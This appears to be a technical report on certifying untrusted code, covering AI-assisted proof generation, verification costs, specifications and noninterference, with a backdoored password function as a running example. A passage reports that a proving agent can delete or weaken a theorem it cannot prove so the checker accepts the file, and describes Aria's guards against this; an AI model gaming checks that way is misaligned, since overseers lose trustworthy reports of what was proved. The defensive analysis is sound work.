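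A checker's model can also differ from the machine on basic operations such as division. *AI-Assisted Formal Verification of the DPDK eBPF Verifier* (Khalili and Cauli, 2026) examines the eBPF checker in DPDK, a set of libraries for processing network packets outside the kernel. The checker used signed division to calculate signed ranges, but DPDK's eBPF programs always divide unsigned numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the same bits can mean −6 or 250. If a program divides them by 2, the checker calculates −3 but the program gets 125. A proof that the checker performs its own calculation correctly would not reveal this error.

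### Taking parts out of the trusted base

Checking a compiler's output is one way to guard against compiler errors. VeriWasm, which Johnson, Thien and colleagues presented in 2021, checks that x86-64 machine code compiled from WebAssembly stays inside its sandbox. It could not have caught Cranelift's ARM64 flaw, but a version for ARM64 would have to reject code that tests one address and loads from another. Such a checker removes the compiler from the trusted base only for isolation. If the compiler mistranslated the password function so that it returned 1 for every guess, the machine code would still pass.

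Johnson, Laufer and colleagues addressed the runtime functions in 2023 with WaVe, which implements WASI, the standard interface through which WebAssembly programs use files and the network. They proved that calls to WaVe preserve the program's memory isolation and confine it to the files and network connections that the host allows. The proof assumes that the operating system carries out each request as specified. It covers only the access rules in the specification, so it does not guarantee that WaVe enforces any rule left out.

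The checker needs only one proof, which then applies to every program it accepts, as with RockSalt, Keel and the ARM64 version of LFI. The difficulty is ensuring that the proof covers the software people run. RockSalt's developers proved one version correct and translated it into C by hand, and Cranelift changed after its developers had verified it. Agni reduces this risk by generating its formulas from the kernel's source code, so there is no separate model to update. Its users still have to trust the translation and the solver, and the translation needed substantial new work when the kernel's code changed.

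*Rex* relies on the Rust compiler instead of a separate check in the kernel. The trusted base also includes Rex's runtime and a library that wraps the kernel's functions. Jia, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler is larger than the eBPF verifier, but consider this acceptable because they don't expect extensions to be hostile. That assumption is unsafe on a host that runs code from strangers.

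### Does AI help the attacker or the checker?

Wasmtime's maintainers used tools based on large language models to find 11 of the 12 flaws fixed in April. Over three weeks, several AI agents analysed the compilers and the riskiest parts of the runtime, then tried to reproduce each suspected bug with a working example. The project already used Rust, random testing and formal verification, and engineers had spent thousands of hours on each compiler. The Bytecode Alliance reports that new findings became rarer after the first week and stopped after the second.

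Flaws could still have remained. In May, Crichton (2026), in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*, announced another release to fix a high-severity flaw, without saying how it was found. stack.watch's *Bytecodealliance Bytecodealliance*, a running list of the organisation's published vulnerabilities, has 6 for 2025 and 65 for 2026. The increase at least partly reflects more intensive searching, so it is poor evidence that the software became less secure.

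AI can also help prove that a kind of error is absent. Khalili and Cauli gave a language model three verification tools and asked it to check that the minimum of a range never exceeds its maximum in DPDK's eBPF checker. The model identified 27 functions that calculate ranges, wrote the test code, ran the tools and explained the failures. It produced its first results in about three hours and eventually found more than 15 bugs. It then proposed fixes and used the tools to prove that they preserved the property. Two of the tools ran out of time on multiplication and division, but the third could handle them.

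The division error was one of these bugs, though the model only partly diagnosed it. A tool had found that dividing the smallest 64-bit signed number by −1 overflows, and the model proposed a special case to prevent this. The fix satisfied the property the model had been asked to prove, but kept the signed division. People who knew how DPDK divides recognised that the calculation should have been unsigned.

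Defenders who knew the code used the tools in both projects, so the results don't show how much the tools would help attackers. Defenders can search for flaws before a release, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. But attackers need only one remaining flaw, and a published fix can point them to one in systems that haven't been updated. Frequent changes also favour attackers, because last year's search or proof doesn't cover code added since.

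A small, stable checker can be trusted further than a large compiler. If its proof is correct, even a more capable search will find no violations of the proved property within the model, so an attacker has to look for errors in the specification, the model or the surrounding software. Code that keeps changing has to be checked again as it changes. Wasmtime's maintainers will require an AI-assisted search for flaws in every new feature that gets their highest level of support. They also plan to verify Cranelift's translation rules after each change, which should catch an error like the ARM64 flaw before it reaches users.

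## What does a proof of full functional correctness cost?

A program can be type-safe, stay inside its sandbox, stop on time and still give the wrong answer. Ruling this out requires a proof of functional correctness, which shows that the program meets a formal specification on every permitted input. Experts used to spend years on such proofs for a single system, and AI now finds many of them in minutes. But each program still needs its own specification, and the proof doesn't reveal mistakes in the specification.

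### A specification for the password loop

A functional specification needs a postcondition, which states what must be true when the code finishes, as well as a precondition. For the password function they are:

- **Precondition:** *n* ≥ 0, and *n* bytes are readable from the address `guess` and from the address `password`.
- **Postcondition:** the function returns 1 if `guess[k]` equals `password[k]` for every *k* from 0 to *n* − 1, and returns 0 otherwise. It changes nothing in memory.

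The invariant from the memory safety proof, that *i* ≥ 0 and the bytes are readable, is too weak for this postcondition because it contains nothing about the values of the bytes. The new proof adds one statement to it:

`guess[k]` equals `password[k]` for every *k* from 0 to *i* − 1

In other words, all the bytes compared so far were equal. The checker tests this as follows:

- **On entry:** *i* is 0, so the program has compared no bytes and there is nothing to prove.
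- **On each iteration:** if the two bytes at position *i* differ, the function returns 0, which is correct because one mismatch is enough. If they are equal, the statement is also true for *i* + 1.
- **At the end:** the loop runs out only when *i* has reached *n*. By then all *n* bytes have matched, so returning 1 is correct.

Together with the argument that *n* − *i* keeps shrinking, this proves the function correct for every guess and every password. Testing can't cover every pair, since there are 2²⁵⁶ pairs of 16-byte strings.

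### A second password hidden in the code

Suppose the producer adds a few lines before the loop:

```c
int check(const unsigned char *guess,
          const unsigned char *password, int n)
{
    static const unsigned char extra[4] = {'x', '7', 'q', '2'};
    int j = 0;
    while (n >= 4 && j < 4 && guess[j] == extra[j])
        j++;
    if (j == 4)
        return 1;

    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
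        if (guess[i] != password[i])
            return 0;
    return 1;
}
```

The function now accepts any guess that begins with `x7q2`, whatever the real password is. Every check described so far still succeeds. The function type-checks and does nothing a sandbox would block. The new loop reads at most four bytes of the guess, and only if the guess has at least four, so the producer can prove that every access is in bounds. The loop runs at most four times, so it adds little to the running time. Random testing would probably miss the change, because only one random guess in about 4.3 billion begins with those four bytes.

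The functional specification does expose it. At the new `return 1`, the producer has to prove that all *n* bytes of the guess match the password, knowing only that the guess begins with `x7q2`. They don't match if the password is `abcd` and the guess is `x7q2`, so no valid proof exists, and a sound checker will reject anything the producer sends.

### What seL4 and CompCert cost

The two best-known proofs of functional correctness for large programs date from the 2000s. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine. Its developers proved in Isabelle that its C code behaves as an abstract specification describes. CompCert is a C compiler, and Leroy and his colleagues proved in Coq that the compiled program behaves as the source program does.

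| | seL4 in 2009 | CompCert in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the program | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | about 5,900 lines of Coq |
| Size of the whole development | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 42,000 lines of Coq, including the compiler |
| Effort | about 20 person-years for the proof | about 3 person-years |

Verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years. About 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could use, and 11 into the kernel's own proof. The developers estimated that verifying another kernel in the same way would take 6 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the total for designing, building and verifying the kernel at about 25 person-years. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code and left out the start-up code and the assembly.

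The developers spent most of their time on invariants. They proved more than 150, many about how the kernel's data structures relate to one another. One is that if an object *x* refers to an object *y*, there is also a way to get from *y* back to *x*. Every kernel operation has to preserve all the invariants, so a small change to the code can require a lot of new proof. One optimisation changed less than 5% of the code, but it took about a person-year to prove the kernel correct again.

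In return, seL4's users got far more than a sandbox provides. If the proof's assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the unverified code hold, the kernel never crashes and every call to it returns. Verifying the C code also uncovered 144 defects, after ordinary use had revealed 16. Many were typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The team later extended the proofs to the kernel's binary code, access control and information-flow control, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

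Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) reports that CompCert had 50,000 lines of Coq and had taken 4 person-years. By 2018 it had reached about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*. The effort per user is low because the theorem covers every program that CompCert compiles, so the people who write those programs don't have to specify anything to benefit from it.

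Leroy also saved work by checking a program's results instead of proving the program correct. In CompCert, an unverified program decides which values to keep in the processor's registers, and a small verified checker then tests its answer.

### AI on the seL4 proofs

Language models at first had little success with proofs like these. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best earlier result on seL4 was GPT-4's average success rate of 27.06% on 340 selected theorems. The paper's own system, from February, proved 51.67% of 660 theorems using a model small enough to run on local hardware.

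*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, March 2026) reports a success rate of up to 77.6% on a benchmark where an earlier system had managed less than 10%. The model suggests one proof step at a time and Isabelle carries it out. Other tools look for counterexamples so the search doesn't waste time on false statements. If the search gets stuck, a conventional automatic prover tries to finish the proof. Experts working with the system did 71.1% less proof writing on average. These percentages come from different sets of theorems, so they show only roughly how fast the field is improving.

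### Aria and the Iris lemmas

Both seL4 systems rely on models trained on seL4 proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) instead uses Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.7. The paper's system, Aria, lets the agent choose how to prove a whole lemma. After each attempt, Coq checks the file. If a step fails, the agent gets the line number, the error message and the goal that was still open, and may try again up to 30 times.

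Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. A person can need hours or days to prove a single Iris lemma, because the proof has to allow for every order in which the threads might act.

| Aria on the Iris core | |
|---|---|
| Lemmas proved | 4,257 of 4,257 |
| Proved at the first attempt | 79.2% |
| Most retries for one lemma | 28 |
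| Mean time per lemma | 321 seconds |
| Longest time for one lemma | about 4.7 hours |
| Total model time | about 380 hours |

It also proved all 217 lemmas that the researchers took from a safety proof for Rust's standard libraries, and all 318 in a library about regular languages, where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

Experts had already stated all the Iris lemmas, so Aria did not have to work out what to prove. They had also published proofs, which the model might have seen in training. Kan and colleagues deleted the proofs from the files and gave the agent no access to the web or the project's history. They report that Aria's proofs differ from the published ones, except in trivial one-line cases.

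As a further check on memorisation, Aria was also tested on 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported to the unfinished Lean version of Iris. It proved all of them in under two hours, 90.3% at the first attempt. The model could not have memorised Lean proofs of these lemmas, since none existed, but it may have learned the main ideas from the proofs in the corresponding Coq modules.

### A compiler proof in 96 hours

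*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to write a long proof that nobody had completed before. The proof shows that one stage of CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Coq, preserves the meaning of programs that terminate. This stage names every intermediate result, so `f(g(x))` becomes `let y = g(x) in f(y)`.

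The work took about 96 hours, and no human wrote any of the proof. Experts had spent several months on the proof for a closely related stage, and one of the new report's authors had once tried to prove this stage by hand but set it aside. The comparison favours the model, because it had the human proof of the related stage as a template and a specialist to guide it. Its proof is also more than 40% longer than the template. But the model did find that the template's argument for programs that run forever doesn't carry over to the new stage, and it proved a counterexample.

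### What a proof costs in dollars

Kan and colleagues ran Aria on a flat-rate subscription, so they give no price per lemma. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) does give prices. It contains 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust, including operating systems, storage systems and a memory allocator. The specifications and code were fixed, and the models had to write the proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. In the normal version of a task, the model could use the helper lemmas that human experts had stated, but not their proofs. The 460 tasks where the experts had relied on such lemmas also had a harder version without them.

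| Model and setting | Tasks proved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, general coding agent | 17% of 849 | $0.80 |
| GPT-5, agent designed for Verus | 56% of 849 | $0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, general coding agent | 81% of 849 | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, general coding agent | 94% of 849 | $13.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no helper lemmas | 87% of 460 | $52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no helper lemmas, hardest project only | 41% of 58 | $96 |

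One attempt at all 849 tasks with Opus 4.5 costs about $11,600, or $13.65 per task. This is much less than years of expert work would cost, but Yang and colleagues doubt that developers will pay tens or hundreds of dollars for one function, especially if they have to pay again after every edit. In one case, Opus 4.5 cost more than $500 and failed. These models date from 2025, so the prices and success rates may already have improved.

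The benchmark is also stronger evidence against memorisation than Aria's Lean lemmas. One of its eight systems, the operating system Atmosphere, was not public when developers trained the models, and Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the Atmosphere tasks. In an operating system project, models also completed 33 proofs that the human experts had not yet finished.

In the harder version, which withholds the experts' lemmas, Opus 4.5 proved 87% of the 460 tasks, compared with 92% of the same tasks when it had the lemmas. Working without them cost almost four times the average price for the full set. In the hardest project, which manages clusters of computers, the experts had used long chains of lemmas. They often proved something stronger than they needed, because only the stronger statement was preserved from one step to the next. Yang and colleagues found that the models had difficulty inventing such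 statements.

### Choosing a program that is easy to prove

How hard a proof is also depends on how the programmer wrote the code. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a function that returns the largest number in a list. If the function compares the first number with the largest of the rest, the proof follows the same pattern, one number at a time. A version that goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far is shorter, but its proof needs an extra lemma about every possible starting value, and nothing in the specification suggests that lemma.

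A system presented in August has a model plan a program and its proof together before writing either. It solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two methods without joint planning. On difficult tasks, it also reduced the cost by up to about 40%.

This helps a producer who writes new code for a host that requires a proof, since the producer can pick the version that is easier to verify. It doesn't help with existing code, and the program that is easiest to verify may be a poor one. Li and colleagues mention searching a sorted list, where looking at every entry in turn is much easier to prove correct than a binary search, but also much slower.

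### What has not become cheaper

In the seL4 project, the abstract specification took about four person-months to write, and the proof took about 20 person-years. AI has reduced the effort of proving, which used to be by far the largest part of the work. As proofs take less effort, deciding what to prove will make up a larger share of the work.

Proving the kernel correct also helped its developers improve the specification. During the first stage of the proof, they changed the abstract specification about 300 times and a more detailed one about 200 times. Around half of these changes related to design bugs. If an AI system does the proving, someone still has to decide each time a proof fails whether the program or the specification is wrong.

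Certifying functional correctness would take substantial work even if the proofs took none, because each program needs its own specification, and specifications for real systems are long. Tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench come with an average of 498 lines of specification, and those in its hardest project average 2,037. In all of the proof results above, someone else had already supplied the statements to be proved.

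### An agent can change the theorem

Kan and colleagues warn that a reliable proof checker is not enough if the agent can edit the file containing the theorem. The agent can delete a lemma it can't prove, or replace it with a weaker one. Coq then accepts the file because every proof in it is valid, even though the agent hasn't proved what it was asked to prove.

For the password function, changing one condition is enough to let a backdoor through. The original postcondition requires the function to return 1 exactly when all the bytes match. If an agent changes this to "returns 1 whenever all the bytes match", the version with the hidden password satisfies it, since that version still accepts the right password. The producer could then send a valid proof with a function that lets in anyone who types `x7q2`.

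Aria therefore puts several checks around the agent:

- It blocks edits that use `Admitted`, a Coq command that accepts a lemma without a proof, and edits that add the goal as an axiom.
- It blocks new imports, so a proof can use only the modules that the file already had.
- After each attempt, it confirms that the target lemma is still there and has not changed.

Yang and colleagues likewise used a program that detects whether a model has altered the task.

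A host should keep its own copy of the theorem and the definitions it uses, and check the submitted proof against those. If the theorem uses the word "match" and the agent redefines it to compare only the first byte, the theorem looks the same but guarantees much less. In proof-carrying code, the host avoids this problem by computing the formula to be proved itself, from its own policy and the code it received.

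### Can AI write the specification?

*FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can help here. Its system writes a specification for every function in a large program and then looks for functions that violate theirs. It found 522 new bugs in programs of up to 143,000 lines that coding agents had written and developers had already tested. It reported a bug only after a test had triggered it.

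Ding and colleagues also show how an AI-written specification can go wrong. One of their examples is a C compiler that Anthropic had built with Claude Code. To save time, the function that checks whether a word is a C keyword rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 characters, so it wrongly rejects `nullptr`. Claude Code then wrote a specification from the function's code and described this rejection as intended behaviour, so a check against that specification would have missed the bug.

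FM-Agent avoids this by also examining a function's callers to infer the behavior they depend on. In the example, this produced a specification that covers all C keywords, and FM-Agent then found the bug.

The hidden password would cause the same problem. A model that sees only the code might infer that the function should return 1 if the guess matches the password or begins with `x7q2`, and the altered function satisfies that specification. The login program that calls the function is a better source for the specification, but if the same untrusted producer wrote both, the login program may also be designed to mislead.

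FM-Agent also doesn't produce proofs. Its specifications are in ordinary English, and it uses a language model to check whether the code satisfies them. In a preliminary test, Claude Code correctly predicted the results of small functions in 438 of 444 cases. That is accurate enough to find many bugs, but a checker that is sometimes wrong is not sound, so a host can't treat its approval as a guarantee.

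Other researchers test the specifications. For their benchmark, Li and colleagues translated the expected behaviour of 108 software libraries into Lean. They checked that each specification agreed with the original library and rejected versions with deliberately changed behaviour. They also used a language model to look for trivial or irrelevant specifications. The password function with the hidden password is an example of a changed version, and a specification that accepts it is too weak. But these tests need a working original, which a host usually doesn't have for new code, and they can catch only the kinds of change that someone thought to try.

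Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models are good at breaking a whole project's goal into the right specification for each function. A model can still produce a useful draft, but someone who knows what the software is for has to review it.

Even the short specification at the start of this section needs such a review. If *n* is 0, there are no bytes to compare, so the function correctly returns 1 for every guess. A login program that sets *n* to the length of the guess will therefore let in anyone who types nothing. Requiring *n* to be at least 1 hardly helps, because a one-byte guess then only has to match the first byte of the password. The precondition should require *n* to be the length of the stored password. The proof is valid without that requirement, so the proof checker will not detect that it is missing.

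## Can noninterference be certified cheaply?

A program can leak a secret without escaping its sandbox. *SecWasm* (Bastys, Algehed and colleagues, 2022) describes a website that rates password strength. Its WebAssembly module has to fetch a password dictionary from another site, and a malicious developer can hide the user's password in the web address that the module requests.

Noninterference requires that changing a program's secret inputs never changes its public outputs, including the address it requests. A checker can enforce a stricter rule, which guarantees noninterference, about as fast as it can check types. Most of the work is in labeling data as secret or public, rewriting secure programs that the stricter rule rejects, and deciding what a program may reveal if it can't do its job without revealing something.

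### Why one run is not enough

Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982 for systems with several users. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Deleting the first group's commands from any sequence of commands must therefore leave the second group's output unchanged.

For a program that reads its inputs at the start and makes no random choices, the definition is simpler. Write *i* =ₗ *i*′ if two inputs agree on everything public, and use the same sign for outputs. A program *S* is noninterferent if, for all inputs *i* and *i*′:

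if *i* =ₗ *i*′, then *S*(*i*) =ₗ *S*(*i*′)

The following program violates this. The variable `secret` is 0 or 1, and `x` is public.

```
x := 0
if secret = 1 then
    x := 1
```

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| `secret` | 0 | 1 |
| `x` at the end | 0 | 1 |

Together, the two runs show that `x` depends on the secret, but either run alone could come from a harmless program. A program that always sets `x` to 0 can produce run A, and one that always sets it to 1 can produce run B. A rule that forbade either run would therefore reject a harmless program.

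Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k*-safety if *k* finite runs are always enough to show a violation. Noninterference is 2-safety for programs like this one, so a monitor that sees only one run can't enforce it exactly.

The same definition covers integrity if "untrusted" replaces "secret" and "trusted" replaces "public". Changing the untrusted inputs must then never change the trusted data. *Wanilla* (Scherer, Blaabjerg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game on an 8-by-8 board. The program checks that both coordinates of a move are less than 8, but not that they are nonnegative. A player can therefore write outside the board and change a string that the program later passes to a privileged function. WebAssembly's validation accepts this program, even though it violates noninterference because the player's untrusted move can change the trusted string.

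### Turning two runs into one

Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk proposed an exact method in 2004, and Terauchi and Aiken developed it further in 2005. The method, called self-composition, joins two copies of a program that have separate variables:

```
x1 := 0
if secret1 = 1 then x1 := 1
x2 := 0
if secret2 = 1 then x2 := 1
```

The original program is noninterferent exactly when the new one always ends with `x1` equal to `x2`. If the program has public inputs, both copies receive the same ones. The equality condition concerns single runs of the new program, so a producer can prove it with loop invariants and send the proof with the code. No proof exists for this example because the copies disagree when `secret1` is 0 and `secret2` is 1.

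The method is sound and complete, but Shemer, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2019), in *Property Directed Self Composition*, give two reasons why it is hard to apply. The first is the number of states. A program with 20 bits of memory has about a million states, and two copies together have about a trillion. The second is that the order in which the copies run can make the proof much harder. Consider a loop that adds up a public list `a` of *n* numbers:

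```
i := 0
sum := 0
while i < n do
    sum := sum + a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

If the second copy starts only after the first has finished, the proof needs an invariant that describes what the first one computed, namely that `sum1` is the total of the first *i* numbers. This amounts to a functional specification of the loop. In a lockstep composition, the copies take turns, one iteration each. The invariant is then `i1` = `i2` and `sum1` = `sum2`, which remains true because both copies add the same number. The proof doesn't need a description of what the loop computes, so the same kind of invariant would work for a complicated hash function.

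Lockstep helps less if a secret determines how often a loop repeats. In an example from Shemer and colleagues, a program inserts a secret number into a public array. One loop counts up to the right position, and after the insertion a second loop continues counting to the end of the array. The final count is the same for every secret. But in lockstep, one copy may leave the first loop while the other is still counting, so their counters differ for a while and the simple invariant fails.

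Shemer and colleagues built a tool that searches for a suitable order and an invariant at the same time. In this example, whichever copy finds its position first inserts its number and moves on to the second loop while the other waits. The copies then advance together, one in each loop, and their counters are always equal. The user must supply the basic statements, such as `i1` = `i2`, from which the tool builds the invariant, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of these statements.

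Clarkson and colleagues built a more general tool for a logic that can compare any fixed number of runs. The tool takes time exponential in the size of the program, which they call impractical for real-world programs.

### When the program makes random choices

Self-composition stops working if a program may behave differently on the same input. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety*, discuss a program with a secret input *h* and a public input *l*:

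- If *h* > *l*, the program adds an arbitrary natural number to *l* and outputs the result.
- Otherwise, it picks an arbitrary natural number and outputs that number or *l*, whichever is larger.

In both cases the output can be any number from *l* upwards, so an observer learns nothing about *h* from the set of possible outputs. But two runs with the same inputs can have different outputs, so the program violates the definition above.

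Generalised noninterference allows such programs. For any two runs *A* and *B*, it requires a run *C* with the public inputs and outputs of *A* and the secret inputs of *B*, so whatever an observer sees could have happened with any secret.

The words "there exists" make this property harder to check. A violation means that no suitable run *C* exists, and no fixed number of runs can show this, because a suitable run might be among those not examined. Generalised noninterference is therefore not *k*-safety for any *k*, and Beutner and Finkbeiner point out that checking it can't be reduced to checking copies of the program.

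One tool treats the problem as a game. An opponent builds the given runs step by step, and the tool must respond by building the matching one. If the tool has a strategy that always works, the matching run always exists. A matching run can also exist when the tool has no such strategy, because the right move may depend on a choice the opponent hasn't made yet. To reduce this problem, the tool can delay its own run until the opponent has made that choice. It solves small examples in a few seconds.

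Generalised noninterference also does not account for probabilities. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, each with probability 1/3. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies the property. But the output matches the secret two times out of three, so it leaks information about the secret.

### A type system for secrets

Volpano, Smith and Irvine presented a method in 1996 that requires much less work. Their type system gives each variable a level, low for public and high for secret. An expression is high if it contains a high variable. The checker also tracks the context, which is high if a secret determines whether the program reaches the current statement.

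In a common form of their rules, the checker treats each kind of statement as follows:

| Statement | What the checker requires |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | max(level of `e`, context) ≤ level of `x` |
| `if e then c else d` | `c` and `d` are valid, in a high context if `e` is high |
| `while e do c` | `c` is valid, in a high context if `e` is high |
| `c; d` | `c` and `d` are both valid |

The assignment rule prevents a program from copying a secret into a public variable. The rule for `if` prevents leaks like the one in the three-line program, where `x := 1` copies nothing secret but runs only if the secret is 1.

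Here is a program that the checker accepts, where `secret` and `y` are high and `n` and `x` are low:

```
y := secret + n
if secret = 0 then
    y := 1
x := n + 1
```

| Assignment | Level of the expression | Context | Level of the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `y := secret + n` | high | low | high | accepted |
| `y := 1` | low | high | high | accepted |
| `x := n + 1` | low | low | low | accepted |

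The checker makes one pass and compares a few labels at each statement, so its running time is proportional to the program's length. It can rule out differences in public values between two runs without comparing the runs themselves. Suppose two runs start with the same public values. As long as they branch on public values, they take the same path. When they branch on a secret, they may take different paths, but neither can change a public variable until the paths rejoin, so their public values still agree when they do.

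The price is that the checker rejects some secure programs. For example:

```
if secret = 0 then
    x := 1
else
    x := 1
```

This program always sets `x` to 1, so it reveals nothing. But the checker rejects both assignments because they are in a high context and `x` is low. To accept the program, the checker would have to compare the values that the two branches assign, and the type system tracks only their levels.

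### Leaks through endless loops

The guarantee covers only runs that finish. If a program can also print public values, the type system accepts this one:

```
i := 0
while true do
    print i
    while i = secret do
        skip
    i := i + 1
```

The inner loop depends on the secret but doesn't assign anything, so it follows the rules. The program prints 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches the secret, then loops forever, so the last number printed is the secret.

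A guarantee with this gap is usually called termination-insensitive noninterference. A checker could treat every loop whose condition depends on a secret as a possible leak, but Scherer and colleagues note that this would be imprecise. A host could also require a proof that every loop ends. Metering doesn't close the gap, since an observer may notice that the program ran out of fuel. Even if every loop ends, the running time may depend on the secret, so it needs a separate check.

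### Checking bytecode

Compiled code is harder to check because it may not mark where a branch's influence ends. In 2013, Barthe, Pichardie and Rezk published an information-flow checker for Java bytecode, which they had proved sound in Coq. Bytecode can jump anywhere within a method, so the checker needs information about which instructions depend on each branch. It can receive this information with the code and test it, much as newer Java virtual machines test a stack map.

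WebAssembly's nested blocks make this easier. They let the checker in SecWasm, a system by Bastys and colleagues, determine from the code where the effect of a branch on secret data ends. If the branch may leave two nested blocks, the context stays high until the end of the outer one.

Memory is the bigger problem because WebAssembly programs compute most addresses at run time, so a checker can't determine in advance whether a load will read a secret. Bastys and colleagues considered fixing the label of every byte in advance, which would prevent programs from reusing memory, and giving each security level its own memory, which works poorly with many levels. They chose instead to label each byte at run time. Each store updates the labels, and each load specifies the highest level it may read.

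For example, suppose bytes 0 to 3 are public and byte 4 is secret. A load of four bytes from address 1 includes the secret byte, so the program stops if the load permits only public data. If the load permits secret data, it succeeds and the result counts as secret.

A program can reveal a secret by stopping. For example, it could store a secret value at some address only if a secret bit is 1, then try to read that address as public. It stops exactly when the bit is 1. SecWasm's guarantee is termination-insensitive, so it doesn't cover this leak. SecWasm also leaves out functions that the host supplies, which real modules need to communicate with the outside world. According to Scherer and colleagues, nobody has implemented SecWasm, so its overhead in practice is unknown.

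A related extension, *CT-Wasm* (2018), adds secret types to WebAssembly's validation for cryptographic code, where the main concern is timing.

*A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza, Zavalía and colleagues, 2025) presents types that record what an eBPF register holds and the range its value can lie in. A tool outside the kernel infers the types, and it took an average of 0.06 seconds on 401 programs, compared with 0.51 for an existing verifier called Prevail. A checker in the kernel could then test the types in linear time, although Hamza and colleagues have not yet built a separate checker.

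One of the properties they check, which they call information-flow safety, only requires that a program never store a pointer in memory that users can read, since a pointer would reveal where the kernel keeps its data. This is a safety property of single runs, not noninterference. The rules allow a program to store any number there, so a program that reads a password from kernel memory and copies it out as a number would pass.

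### What a more precise analysis costs

Scherer and colleagues wanted to accept more secure programs without giving up soundness. In one of their examples, a program receives a message that may contain a secret session number. If it does, the program authorises the message and sets the session number to zero. The program then calls an untrusted logging function that can read all of memory. This call leaks nothing because the session number is zero in every case. But a type system would reject the program because it sets the number to zero only after branching on the secret.

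The Wanilla tool tracks both values and labels. When two paths meet, it compares the values the program could have on each path. If they all match, it removes the secret label, so it accepts the logging example.

This precision takes time. Wanilla took between 3.4 and 222 seconds on each of three real smart contracts (blockchain programs) and a fourth written for testing. The largest contract had 16,538 instructions, so Wanilla processed about 75 per second. Z3, a widely used automatic solver, hadn't finished some of the queries about these contracts after seven hours, so Scherer and colleagues wrote a faster but less precise solver. On 311 separate small test cases, Z3 gave the correct result every time, while the faster solver raised false alarms in 113.

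### Who writes the labels?

A host can label just the functions it offers to programs, rather than every variable, and a tool can work out the rest. For example, some smart contract lotteries choose winners using data about the current block, which a skilled attacker can predict. Scherer and colleagues labelled the outputs of two functions that supply this data as untrusted and required two functions that transfer tokens to depend only on trusted data. These labels covered a collection of 82 contracts, and 79 passed immediately because they didn't use both kinds of function.

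In this form, noninterference can take little effort to certify, because one set of labels serves all programs, no program needs manual work, and a type checker needs only one pass. Researchers have also used type checking to control information flow in code that AI agents write.

Labels inside programs require more work. Scherer and colleagues report that adding security policies to code and determining whether it complies are labour-intensive, which limits the number of test programs available. *Static Information Flow Control Made Simple*, a 2022 workshop abstract, notes that systems that rely on such labels have seen little use and that programmers have to reason about complicated arrangements of labels. Programs that have to reveal part of a secret are a further problem, because labelling the host's functions doesn't determine how much they may reveal.

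### Releasing one bit of a password

The password function can't satisfy noninterference, because its public result has to depend on the stored password. The type system rejects it at `return 0`, which sets that result after a comparison with a secret byte.

The policy therefore needs a declassification that covers whether the guess is correct and nothing else. Clarkson and colleagues express this by comparing fewer pairs of runs. For any guess *g* and any passwords *p* and *p*′:

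if *g* is correct for both *p* and *p*′ or for neither, the function must return the same result for both

The table tests three versions of the function against this policy:

| Version | Guess | Result if the password is `abcd` | Result if the password is `wxyz` | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | `azzz` | 0 | 0 | no |
| compares only the first byte | `azzz` | 1 | 0 | yes |
| also accepts `x7q2` | `x7q2` | 1 | 1 | no |

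The original's proof of functional correctness directly implies that it satisfies the policy for all guesses and passwords. The version with a hidden second password also satisfies the policy, since its result depends only on the guess and on whether the guess is correct. That version lets an intruder in but reveals nothing extra about the real password. A host needs to check both properties to exclude both problems.

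A type checker can accept the function if the programmer rewrites it with a special operation that makes a secret value public:

```
equal := 1
for each i from 0 to n - 1
    if guess[i] != password[i] then
        equal := 0
return declassify(equal)
```

If `equal` is secret, the assignments follow the rules, and only the last line makes an exception. The checker can list every such exception in a program, but it can't determine which are acceptable. A hostile producer could also write `declassify(password[0])`, so the host has to approve each exception.

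Even an exception that looks harmless can reveal too much. The policy above applies to each call separately, and the caller chooses *n*, so an attacker can learn the whole password without violating the policy. The attacker sets *n* to 1 and tries the 256 possible first bytes until the function returns 1, then sets *n* to 2 and finds the second byte the same way. A 16-byte password takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 calls, instead of up to 2¹²⁸.

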